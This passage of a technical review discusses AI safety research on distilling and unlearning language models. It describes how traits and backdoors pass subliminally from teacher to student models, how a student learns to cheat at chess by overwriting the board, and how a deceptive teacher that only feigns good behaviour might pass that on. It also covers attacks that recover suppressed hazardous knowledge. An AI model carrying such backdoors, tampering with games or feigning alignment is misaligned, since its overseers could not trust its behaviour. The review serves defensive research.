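Tang and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They used families of small models that differ only in initialization or in the order of pretraining data. Some published Pythia models that were supposed to have different initial weights turned out to share them, so they trained new ones. For each pair, they trained many students with different settings on numbers generated by a biased teacher, then counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did.

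| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initialization and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

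In language models too, traits can transfer through numbers without a shared initialization, but such transfer is usually rare and weak. Among the exceptions, one student gained 61 points from a teacher with a different initialization and data order. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text.

On-policy distillation transferred preferences between models much more reliably. Tang and colleagues removed any of the student's text that mentioned the preferred animal, yet a preference for bears still transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the teacher's probabilities included one for "bear" at every position, so the student could learn the preference directly, much as Hinton's student learned about 3s from pictures of other digits. When training used only the teacher's ten or so most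 likely tokens, leaving animal names out of the loss eliminated almost all the transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one, though some remained when the teacher and student were the same model.

Preferences also pass between model families through ordinary prose. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher with a strong preference for, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions, and filters remove every answer that seems to refer to the country. Feng and colleagues report that later work found faint traces of the preference in the remaining text, and that people and language models could often spot them. Unlike the transfer through numbers, this transfer probably happens because the filtering fails. Developers still face the same problem, because a set of answers that looks clean can change an unrelated student.

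### Skills and backdoors

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a system prompt can produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) tested whether more complicated things can pass too. In one experiment, the teacher learned to imitate a small random network that turns four whole numbers into four others. Nobody could guess this function, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The teacher then wrote lists of words and answered everyday questions, and the researchers removed all text containing digits or words connected with the task.

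They also tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The teacher answered in French if the prompt mentioned a woman's name and in English otherwise. Its student trained only on number sequences, which contained no names or French.

| What the teacher had learned | Student | Teacher | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random network (share of variation explained) | 38% | 92% | 27% for the best linear formula |
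| Counting letters (correct answers) | 59.8% | 95.2% | 27.3% for the original model |
| French after a woman's name | 23.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% for the same student on other prompts |
| Cheating at chess (games with an attempt) | 58.3% | Nearly all | 10.9% for the original model |

In the chess test, the model can beat its opponent only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board. Students learned to do this from number sequences as well.

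The backdoor result is the most worrying, because the student learned both the behaviour and its trigger without seeing either. When prompts mentioned women's names that weren't in the teacher's training, the student also answered in French 20.2% of the time.

Steering vectors explain these results less well. For the random network, the best single vector did as well as the student on ordinary test questions. But adding 0.5 to every input cut the vector's score from 39% to 11%, and the student's only from 38% to 29%.

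The experiments used conditions that favour transfer. In all but the letter-counting experiment, the main results came from students that learned from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. A student trained on the plain text learned nothing about the random network except the format of the answers. The backdoor did pass through plain number sequences, but the student needed about 3.4 million examples before it first answered in French. In the main backdoor experiment, the researchers also kept only the half of the answers most typical of the teacher.

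Every successful student was a copy of the teacher's base model. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the letter-counting teacher's answers instead, it scored 9.5%, almost the same as a control student's 9.3%. The Nemotron model could learn the task when they taught it directly, so the failure was in the transfer.

This is another reason not to rely on leaving a subject out of the transfer set to keep it out of an ablated model, at least when the teacher and student share a base model.

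### Reducing and detecting the transfer

The simplest precaution is to use a student from a different model family than the teacher, or to mix text from several unrelated teachers. If the student has to be a copy of the teacher's base model, the developer can change how the student trains.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, propose liminal training, which penalizes the student for moving away from its original predictions:

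$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda(t)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_0 \,\Vert\, q\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss on the teacher's text, and $q_0$ and $q$ are the student's predictions before and during training. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda(t)$, stays at 1 for the first pass through the data and then falls to zero by the end of the third.

Five models trained this way on number sequences gained 0.2 percentage points in their preference for the teacher's animal, compared with 3.0 points after ordinary training. The students might simply have learned less of everything, so the researchers also tested mathematics solutions written by biased teachers, from which students could learn a useful skill. The trait gain fell from 3.3 points to 0.85, while the improvement in mathematics fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2. Llama-3-8B lost more of its improvement,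 about 7 points.

Applying the penalty early in training worked better than applying it late, and the method reduced transfer more consistently than paraphrasing the prompts or freezing some of the layers. But the trait didn't disappear, and Gemma-3-4B still gained 4.1 points.

This penalty helps, although Feng and colleagues found that penalties strengthen subliminal learning. Their penalties on the weights let the student fit the teacher's numbers as long as it did so with a small or simple change. Liminal training limits how far the predictions themselves can change, including those at the few positions where the teacher's trait shows. This probably explains much of the difference between the results, but not all of it. Feng and colleagues also found that a stronger KL penalty increased the transfer in an experiment where models learned from pairs of better and worse answers. They also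 chose the learning rates that produced the strongest trait. A developer shouldn't assume that a penalty is safe without testing the student.

Researchers can also look for a hidden trait before training a student on the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt that makes a dataset most predictable. They prove that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, no prompt makes it more predictable than the teacher's own. Their method, SALVE, first finds a list of numbers that works as a prompt, then has the model put it into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. On number sequences from teachers prompted to love a particular animal, SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. For one of the number datasets, it recovered a prompt about an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

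SALVE also recovered the trait from data that had no visible effect on students. The trait appeared in those students when Hu and colleagues changed how they trained them, for example by training only the layer that represents the input tokens. A dataset that looks harmless with one student or training method may therefore be harmful with another.

### When the teacher hides what it can do

A developer may worry less about a teacher's general preferences than about behaviour it rarely shows, such as a backdoor or misbehaviour when unmonitored. Distillation might not pass on such behaviour because the student's training data contains no examples of it.

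A backdoor can pass to the student only if it changes the teacher's outputs, however slightly, on the ordinary inputs in the transfer set. If a teacher with a backdoor and one without gave exactly the same outputs on the whole set, students with the same starting weights and training would also be exactly the same. Subliminal learning shows that such changes are common, because training a teacher to do one thing usually alters its output probabilities on other inputs.

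Neural Attention Distillation, a method from 2021, uses distillation to remove backdoors from image classifiers. A defender fine-tunes a copy of the infected network on a small set of clean images, then uses the copy as a teacher for the original. The original learns to match which parts of each image the teacher's intermediate layers respond to most. This largely erased the backdoors with about 5% of the training data. It doesn't show that an infected teacher will produce a clean student, because fine-tuning had already removed some of the teacher's backdoor and the method uses the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its outputs.

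Distillation may not remove a backdoor, but it can weaken one considerably. The students used the French backdoor on about a quarter of the prompts that should have triggered it, compared with nearly all for their teachers. An attacker who controls the teacher's data could probably strengthen the backdoor again by choosing the most typical answers, as Dubiński and colleagues did.

Desirable behaviour can also get lost if the transfer set doesn't show it. A set of mathematics problems contains nothing for the teacher to refuse, so the student learns nothing about refusing from it and may gradually lose the effects of earlier safety training. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, students trained on mathematics traces complied with harmful requests more often than before. A developer who wants a reasoning student to refuse such requests should include some in the transfer set, with the teacher's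 refusals, and then test the student.

### Would a fresh student leave deception behind?

Lee, lead author on *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, has suggested that distillation could help with deceptive models. Suppose a model only pretends to behave well and still has harmful aims or abilities in its weights. Lee conjectures that a student distilled from it, starting from random weights, would have a better chance of being what the teacher pretends to be. The student would learn everything from the teacher's outputs, so if those were always safe, it would have to extrapolate beyond what it had learned to behave harmfully. Lee describes this reasoning as speculative.

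The conjecture depends partly on the claim that hidden traits pass only between models with the same starting weights, which was reasonable after the first experiments but is now too strong. Brockers and colleagues' digit students learned with random hidden layers, and Tang and colleagues found transfer between language models with unrelated starting weights. But transfer through plain text between unrelated models was usually weak, and the Nemotron student learned nothing from its Qwen teacher. Lee's unlearning experiments also support the claim, since students that started from random weights didn't inherit abilities their teachers had suppressed.

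Tang and colleagues' work comes closest to testing a fresh student. They used on-policy distillation to teach a preference for bears to versions of Pythia saved at different points in its 143,000 steps of pretraining. Versions from 2,000 steps acquired almost nothing from fully trained teachers, but versions from 4,000 steps acquired the preference. A new student that learns from the same teacher throughout its training may therefore resist hidden traits only briefly at the start.

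A deceptive teacher might never write anything harmful but still give harmful continuations a slightly higher probability than an honest model would. A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities could learn this tendency, while one trained on a modest amount of text it wrote would probably learn much less of it. The teacher must also behave well on every prompt in the transfer set. If it misbehaves on prompts that seem to offer a good opportunity, the student will learn to misbehave on similar ones.

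Even a student that inherits no deception may be unsafe. Its training determines how it behaves on inputs like those in the transfer set, but not on other inputs. Stanton and colleagues found that student image classifiers often disagreed with their teachers. A student language model could similarly develop behaviors that its teacher did not have, even in hidden form.

The conjecture is plausible for a student that starts from random weights and learns from a wide range of carefully checked text. It is much weaker for distillation as companies usually practise it, where the student starts from a pretrained model, often the same one as its teacher. These experiments used owls, French and chess as stand-ins, and none of the teachers actively concealed anything. A more direct test would distill the French-speaking teacher into a student with random weights, using ordinary text without women's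 names, and then check how the student answers a prompt from a woman.

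## Removing a capability by unlearning first and distilling second

Lee and colleagues suppressed the Korean in a bilingual model, then distilled that model into a randomly initialized network. The new network relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model never trained on Korean. An earlier experiment in the paper shows why the random initialization matters.

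### Matching an oracle

Lee and colleagues first tested whether making a model behave exactly like an oracle is enough to remove a capability. They trained an oracle and used its outputs as the model's training targets.

Their language models were small versions of Gemma 2 with 100 million parameters. The original model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the oracle on a billion tokens of English only. They repeated the experiment for arithmetic with 300-million-parameter models trained on equations and word problems mixed with English text. Here the original model learned all four operations, while the oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

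They then distilled each oracle into two students, using forward KL and a transfer set that included the unwanted subject. One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students' outputs matched the oracle's almost exactly, so ordinary tests of Korean could not have distinguished the three models.

The researchers then tested relearning by fine-tuning all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean text the original model had learned from. They tried ten learning rates. The student that started from the original model recovered its Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The pattern was the same for multiplication and division.

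The outputs were nearly the same, so the difference must lie in the weights. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a very small example of how this can happen. A model multiplies its input, which is always 1 or −1, by two weights *a* and *b*, and the task is to output the input unchanged. The loss and its slopes are

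$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = (ab-1)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = (ab-1)\,a$$

If *a* = 0, the model always outputs zero, whatever *b* is. With *b* = 1, the slope for *a* is −1, and a single training step with a learning rate of 1 raises *a* to 1 and solves the task. With *b* = 0, both slopes are zero, so training changes neither weight. Like the Korean grammar left in a suppressed model, the weight *b* has no effect on the outputs until a small change elsewhere reconnects it.

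The student that started from the original model had trained for longer than the other two models, so it might learn any new language faster, not just Korean. Testing all three on a language that none of them had seen would show how much of that student's advantage is specific to Korean.

Other work suggests that outputs are a poor guide to what a model has lost. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that a model's outputs can suggest it has forgotten something that is still recoverable from its internal activations. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested 820 attempts at unlearning made-up facts, using oracle models that had learned everything except those facts. It found that scoring a model by how closely its outputs match the oracle's on questions used in training can reward the model for knowledge it has kept.

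### Three ways to suppress a capability

A developer who had an oracle wouldn't need unlearning, so Lee and colleagues made their teachers with three existing unlearning methods. These methods needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

Gradient Difference (GradDiff) raises the ordinary loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

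The loss on the forget set can rise without limit, so the method makes the model much worse at predicting that text than a model that knows nothing about it. The original model's loss was 3.5 on Korean and 4.94 on English. GradDiff raised the Korean loss above 30 at every learning rate the researchers tried, so the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of less than one in ten trillion. The English loss rose to 5.08 at most.

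Maximizing Entropy (MaxEnt) instead makes the model guess. On forget examples, it pushes the model's probabilities *q* towards the uniform distribution *u*, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaxEnt}} = D_{\text{KL}}(u, q) + L_{\text{retain}}$$

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.45. MaxEnt brought the Korean loss to 12.38 and left the English loss at 4.99, so the model was close to guessing at random in Korean and nearly as good as before in English.

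Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on the activations inside the model. If *h* is the model's activations at some chosen layers, and $h_0$ is what the original model's activations would be on the same text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert h(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,r \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert h(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2$$

Here *r* is a random direction, *c* sets how far to push the activations along it, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. On forget examples, the later layers receive activations that have little to do with the text and can make little use of them. RMU did more damage than the other methods in the language experiment. Even at the lowest learning rate, the English loss rose to 5.46, while the Korean loss rose only to 7.3.

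All three methods need careful tuning. With GradDiff on arithmetic, the model still solved 83% of multiplication and division problems after unlearning at a learning rate of 0.000007, but only 1.5% at 0.000008.

### Distilling the suppressed models

Lee and colleagues then distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialized network of the same design, a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill. The student trained on the teacher's soft targets for the whole pretraining mixture, for as many steps as pretraining had taken. The mixture included the Korean text, so for half of its training the student learned to imitate the teacher's noise.

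The text used for distillation needs no labels. A developer who filters the pretraining data has to decide whether to keep each document. With Unlearn-and-Distill, the developer labels a few examples for the unlearning step, and the suppressed teacher's outputs then serve as the training targets for distillation.

In the relearning tests, the suppressed models recovered Korean quickly, while their students took much longer, some nearly as long as the oracle. The same was true of multiplication and division, except that the RMU teacher's student was noticeably less resistant to relearning than the other students, though still much more resistant than its teacher.

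The RMU teacher was also the worst of the arithmetic teachers. The table compares it with MaxEnt, showing the share of problems each model solved:

| Model | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| After MaxEnt | 80% | 1.3% |
| After RMU | 62% | 6.8% |

A teacher that still solves 6.8% of multiplication and division problems probably assigns a noticeable probability to the right answer on many others, and its student can learn from all of these probabilities. This is an inference from one comparison, and RMU may have other weaknesses. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), which compared many unlearning methods, found that GradDiff and similar methods generally resist relearning better than RMU.

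### Leaks through the soft targets

Distillation can also fail when the suppression looks complete. In a test with simple children's stories, Lee and colleagues suppressed a small model's ability to tell stories about trees, then distilled the model. The student relearned the ability easily. The researchers say this wouldn't have happened if they had trained a new model on data without the tree stories.

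A story about a park or a bird has many places where "tree" is a natural next word. The teacher may still have given the word a fairly high probability there, because the unlearning only affected stories that were clearly about trees. Korean words rarely fit into an English sentence, so the English half of the transfer set had far fewer places where Korean could leak through.

The researchers also distilled a teacher without suppressing anything first, simply leaving the unwanted subject out of the transfer set. The student in the children's stories experiment learned the subject anyway, but leaving out the Korean documents worked in the language experiment. A bilingual teacher therefore doesn't seem to pass on much Korean through English text, at least in models this small.

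They give a more practical example, in which a company has data centres in two towns and the developer wants to remove the location of one. The developer deletes every sentence that mentions the secret site but keeps a harmless one about the other. When the teacher processes the words "the company's data centre is in" in that sentence, it assigns a high probability to both towns, so the student learns both locations.

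A commenter who works on unlearning doubted that suppressing the teacher with RMU would solve this problem. The commenter thought an RMU model behaves roughly like a filter that produces noise if the text looks harmful and otherwise leaves the original model's probabilities unchanged. If so, its probabilities on harmless text would leak as much as the original's, and a low-compute classifier that marks harmful tokens would work as well. The researchers suspect that unlearning also makes small but important changes to the probabilities on harmless text. Neither side had tested this, and the commenter was only about 60% sure.

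The distillation temperature could also affect the leak. Lee and colleagues distilled at a temperature of 1 and suggest that a different temperature might make distillation faster. But Behrens and Zdeborová found that students recovered a teacher's memorized data best at fairly high temperatures, so a developer who raises the temperature to save compute may also transfer more of the suppressed capability. Nobody has tested this with a suppressed language model.

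Training on the teacher's text, without its probabilities, would probably leak less. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained on a teacher's text inherited little of its hidden tendency to refuse when a trigger appeared, while students trained on its logits could inherit considerably more. Text can still leak traits, especially in large amounts. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), increasing the number of unrelated examples from 1,000 to 40,000 raised the number of animal preferences that stood out clearly in the students from 2 out of 16 to 14. Some transfer also occurred between different model families, though it was noisier.

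### Damaging the student instead of replacing it

A student with random weights has to relearn everything, including the English that nobody wanted to remove. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a cheaper method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), which damages a copy of the suppressed model and then repairs it:

1. Suppress the capability with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Make a copy of the suppressed model and damage all its weights.
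3. Distill the suppressed model into the damaged copy until the copy reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

The formula for the damage is

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where *N* is random noise of the kind normally used to initialize a network, $\alpha$ sets how much damage to do, and $\beta$ scales the noise. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the student is a random network and the method becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

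Suppose one weight is 0.5, the noise for it is 0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The new weight is

$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.012 = 0.212$$

Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the weight, and the noise adds very little. This agrees with the researchers' tests, in which $\alpha$ had a large effect on both robustness and the compute required, while $\beta$ mattered much less, although noise did help when $\alpha$ was 0.1.

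To measure robustness, they compared each UNDO model with two others after the same relearning attack:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Each *P* is a model's performance on the unwanted subject after relearning. The unlearned model has gone through step 1 only, and the filtered model is the oracle. Suppose that after the attack the unlearned model solves 80% of multiplication problems, the oracle 50% and the UNDO model 65%. The robustness is then (65 − 80)/(50 − 80), or 50%. The oracle's 50% is realistic because this attack taught the real oracle about half of the arithmetic it had never seen.

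More damage gave more robustness but took longer to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even an $\alpha$ of 0.2 helped. For arithmetic, robustness improved meaningfully only when $\alpha$ was at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the oracle's robustness with 60% to 80% of the compute needed to train the oracle. Adding all the noise at once took less compute than adding it in several rounds, though the researchers didn't study this in detail.

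They also compared UNDO with three other methods meant to resist relearning. Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM) searches for weights where small changes make little difference, Representation Noising (RepNoise) adds noise to the model's activations on the forget set, and UNDIAL uses distillation without damaging the weights. After 500 steps of relearning, UNDO kept its advantage over the other methods in both experiments and came closest to data filtering.

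### Leaks through the weights

UNDO gives unwanted knowledge a second way to reach the student, because the student keeps part of the suppressed model's weights. At an $\alpha$ of 0.6, the student keeps 40% of each of those weights, which still contain knowledge of Korean.

How much of this survives the repair probably depends on whether the student returns to its old solution or finds a new one. Stanton and colleagues' image classifiers returned to the teacher's solution only if they started with enough of its finished weights. If language models behave similarly, a moderately damaged UNDO student may return to nearly its old weights, including those that support Korean. This is speculative, but it would explain why low values of $\alpha$ gave such poor protection in the arithmetic case.

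The shared weights could also help traits pass from teacher to student undetected. The digit students that learned from noise needed an output layer compatible with their teacher's, and an UNDO student starts with a shrunken copy of its teacher's output layer. A student with random weights starts without this connection, so it is probably safer if the developer has the resources to train one.

### A test on hazardous knowledge

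Lee and colleagues made the Korean and arithmetic models for the experiment. They also tested UNDO on an existing model, Gemma-2-2B, using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity.

The benchmark's forget and retain documents differ in many irrelevant ways, and the researchers think unlearning methods learned to tell them apart by these differences. The methods then did well in training but failed on the actual questions. So the researchers had another language model turn both sets of documents into questions and answers of the same style.

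They suppressed the knowledge with MaxEnt or RMU, shrank every weight by a quarter ($\alpha$ = 0.25, with no noise), and then distilled. They attacked the results with seven relearning set-ups that used different data and text lengths. In some, they first shrank the weights by 5%, which made RepNoise much easier to undo.

UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning in biology and cybersecurity. However, its models scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Given this loss of general ability, UNDO was about as good as the other methods overall, without the clear lead it had in the smaller experiments.

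More damage would have given more robustness, but the model couldn't recover from it:

| $\alpha$ | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so a score of 25% is no better than guessing.

Lee and colleagues blame a lack of training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, which is 0.015% of the 2 trillion Google used to pretrain Gemma, and they didn't have Google's original data. In the smaller experiments, repairing the damage at an $\alpha$ of 0.6 took about 20% of the pretraining data for arithmetic and 35% for language. The same shares of Gemma's data would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times what they used.

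This explanation is plausible, since an UNDO run took only about seven hours on one GPU, but it remains a guess until someone runs the experiment with enough data. Dangerous biology also overlaps with ordinary biology far more than Korean does with English, which could limit the method no matter how much data the developer has.

### Whether robust unlearning can be cheap

Lee has since argued that unlearning probably can't match retraining at a much lower cost if the result has to survive a determined attacker.

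According to Lee, training finds weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many capabilities at once. Removing one capability completely would require rebuilding the structure that supports it, and the work would grow with the amount of structure that has to change. Most unlearning methods hardly change the weights, so the structure survives, and fine-tuning only has to reconnect it to the outputs. Lee therefore thinks robust removal requires substantial damage to the model, though damage alone doesn't guarantee it. The developer still has to repair the model and then attack it to see whether the capability comes back.

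Lee's position has some theoretical support. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) considers methods that guarantee a result close to retraining, after a fixed number of steps, whatever weights they start from. Such a method would also have to work on random weights, which would make it a way to train a model from scratch, so it can't be much faster than ordinary training. The paper describes this as a tension rather than a strict impossibility. The argument might not apply to a method that exploits something about the particular model.

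*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves a related result for linear models. Suppose two models learn from the same two datasets in opposite orders, and a developer then raises the loss on the same forget set in both. After *t* steps, the difference between their weights is

$$\Delta\theta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta\theta_0$$

where *M* depends on the forget set and the learning rate. This difference can only stay the same or grow. In a direction where *M* multiplies by 0.1, it grows 117-fold in 50 steps. So the same procedure can't bring both models close to the same retrained model. Both theoretical results concern matching a retrained model, however, and a model could lose its Korean without matching anything.

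Several experiments seem to contradict the idea that robust removal requires damaging the model. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) attacked 50 unlearned models with the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuning could usually undo unlearning that took place after the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, but whatever had been removed before that point stayed removed.

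*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) also questions whether general damage helps. Earlier work had suggested moving a model's weights as far as possible from their starting values. The paper found that distance alone predicts robustness poorly, because it doesn't distinguish changes aimed at the unwanted knowledge from random ones. Changes that affect the forget set and spare the retain set were more robust.

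UNDO worked well in the small experiments, although by this reasoning it should have worked badly because it damages the whole model. This may be because the researchers repaired the damage themselves. They trained the damaged model to imitate a suppressed teacher, so the repair favoured the wanted abilities. If a method leaves the damage unrepaired, an attacker's fine-tuning can restore the model's general abilities and the unwanted capability together.

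Methods that need less compute are also still improving. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes an addition to existing methods that consistently lowered accuracy after relearning on both parts of WMDP, without training a new student. It also found that knowledge can still return after CIR, and that SAM's benefits are inconsistent. But a model unlearned with a better method can still relearn much faster than an oracle, and Lee's claim is about matching the oracle.

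For now, Lee's argument is a reasonable explanation of why so many methods have failed, but it isn't a proof, and Lee doesn't claim it is. It is most convincing for broad abilities, such as knowing a language, because a single fact may occupy a small enough part of the network for a targeted change to remove it.

### Cost, scale and overlap

The commenter who doubted RMU also found UNDO's results disappointing. Reaching 50% robustness took around 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch, and the commenter had hoped for nearly full robustness at 1%. Lee and colleagues replied that developers didn't have this trade-off before, and that companies probably have faster ways to distill. They were also surprised that full distillation took as much compute as retraining. Besides the temperature, they suspect that they stopped pretraining too early, which made retraining appear to need little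 compute.

The extra compute this method needs depends on whether the developer already planned to distill the model. Google already trains its smaller Gemma models by distillation, and a company in that position could suppress the unwanted capability in the teacher first. GradDiff and MaxEnt took at most 100 steps in these experiments, so this would add very little compute, though it would slightly damage the teacher. A company that has only a finished model and no plans to distill it would have to do most of a new training run.

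Suppressing a capability first also has an advantage over filtering when the developer isn't sure what to remove. The developer can test the suppressed teacher before distilling it, and suppress it again if it still answers dangerous questions. With filtering, the developer finds out whether the right documents were removed only after training the model. The commenter accepted a similar point about UNDO, that a run with little damage, which takes less compute, could be a useful trial before a full distillation.

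The objection about scale is harder to answer. The models with the best results had at most 300 million parameters and saw at most 2 billion tokens, and Lee expects the amount of damage needed to depend on the model's size, its training time and the capability. The experiment with the most realistic model had the weakest results. Korean is also unusually easy to separate from English. UNDO needed more damage for the arithmetic operations, which share digits and phrasing. Distillation failed for the stories about trees, which overlapped most with the material to be kept.

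Lee and colleagues tested only relearning attacks. Distillation may also protect against attempts to recover a capability with clever prompts. *DUET* (2026) starts with a teacher prompted to refuse to discuss Harry Potter. Adding an instruction to ignore the earlier one largely restored the teacher's answers but had little effect on a student trained to imitate the refusals. This test did not measure resistance to fine-tuning.

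No other group seems to have published a direct replication of Unlearn-and-Distill on a larger model. O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained with and without the documents about biological threats, would suit such a replication well. Researchers could suppress knowledge of these threats in the unfiltered model, distill that model into a randomly initialized network of the same design, and use the filtered model as the oracle.

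## Other ways to build a student that lacks a capability

Unlearn-and-Distill takes about as much compute as pretraining. A developer can also keep a capability out of a student by changing the teacher's outputs, the transfer set or the pretraining text, or by confining a subject to particular weights during training and deleting those weights afterwards.

### Changing the teacher's outputs

The cheapest methods take a copy of the full model as the student and give it a teacher that behaves badly on the forget set. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, use two teachers. The competent one is the original model, and the incompetent one is a network with random weights. The loss on each example is

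$$\mathcal{L} = (1-u)\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{competent}}, q) + u\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{incompetent}}, q)$$

where *q* is the student's prediction, and *u* is 1 for examples in the forget set and 0 for the rest.

In one test, the researchers removed rockets from the vehicles category of an image classifier with 20 broad categories. The original network classified 82% of rockets as vehicles, compared with 3% for a network retrained without rockets and 2% for the student. The student's accuracy on everything else fell only from 85.8% to 85.1%. The method needs one pass through the forget set and 30% of the other data, and was about 70 times faster than retraining.

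The right accuracy on forgotten examples is sometimes well above zero. A network that had never trained on pictures of babies still classified 82% of them as people, because it had learned from pictures of older people. The student classified 77% of them as people. In a test on medical recordings, fine-tuning on random labels cut accuracy on the forgotten examples to 30%, while a network retrained without them got 70% right. Accuracy that far below the retrained network's may mean that the model still recognizes the examples.

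By that standard, the student that forgot rockets also falls slightly short. The researchers ran an attack that estimates the probability that an example was in the training data. The estimates for rockets were 0.98 with the original network, 0.52 with the retrained one and 0.00 with the student, so the student responds to rockets differently from a network that never learned them. All five of the paper's measures depend only on outputs. Lee and colleagues' students that started from the original weights relearned quickly despite matching an oracle, and this paper's students probably would too.

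Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, use the model's own predictions as the teacher, with one change. At each position in a passage to be forgotten, they subtract a number $\gamma$ from the logit of the passage's actual next token. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, the student's target is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-\gamma}}{p\,e^{-\gamma} + 1 - p}$$

and the other tokens keep their relative proportions. A token with a probability of 90% drops to 31% when $\gamma$ is 3, and to 0.04% when it is 10. The target is fixed, so training has somewhere to stop, unlike with GradDiff.

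They tested this on passages that a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters had memorized. With $\gamma$ = 3, a score for how much the model reproduced fell from 0.202 to 0.111, while a score for writing quality fell only from 0.718 to 0.674. Raising the loss until the model had forgotten a similar amount cut the writing score to 0.119. With $\gamma$ = 10, the model reproduced almost none of the passages, but its writing score fell to 0.450.

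The method is better suited to removing exact wording than a whole subject. If the model's second choice of word is a synonym, the student will probably state the same fact in other words.

*DUET*, the method with a teacher prompted to know nothing about Harry Potter, needs even less data. The student gets each question without the prompt and learns to match the teacher's logits for the token that follows:

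$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k \in \text{top } K} \ell\big(z_k(x),\; v_k(\text{prompt} + x)\big)$$

Here *z* and *v* are the student's and teacher's logits, $\ell$ measures the difference while limiting the effect of outliers, and *K* is 1,000. Training used 100 questions about the books and 100 about other things. On 500 new questions, a score for overlap with the right answers fell from 40.0 to 6.0, and the score on MMLU stayed at 61.5%. In another test, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 63.7% to 29.4%; guessing would give 25%.

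The teacher's prompt has to be specific. When the teacher was told not to answer any questions, the student forgot less about Harry Potter and much more about everything else. But even with a good prompt, the student mostly learns to begin its answer with a word like "Unfortunately", which looks much more like suppressing knowledge than removing it.

The student also can't know less than the teacher appears to know. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, found that a text prompt did little to stop a model from revealing private facts about people in pictures, lowering its overlap score only from 0.571 to 0.462. Adding noise to the picture as well lowered the teacher's score to 0.109, and its student scored 0.200.

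All of these students start from the full model. The methods are useful for changing behaviour quickly, and any of them could produce the suppressed teacher for Unlearn-and-Distill.

### Changing the transfer set

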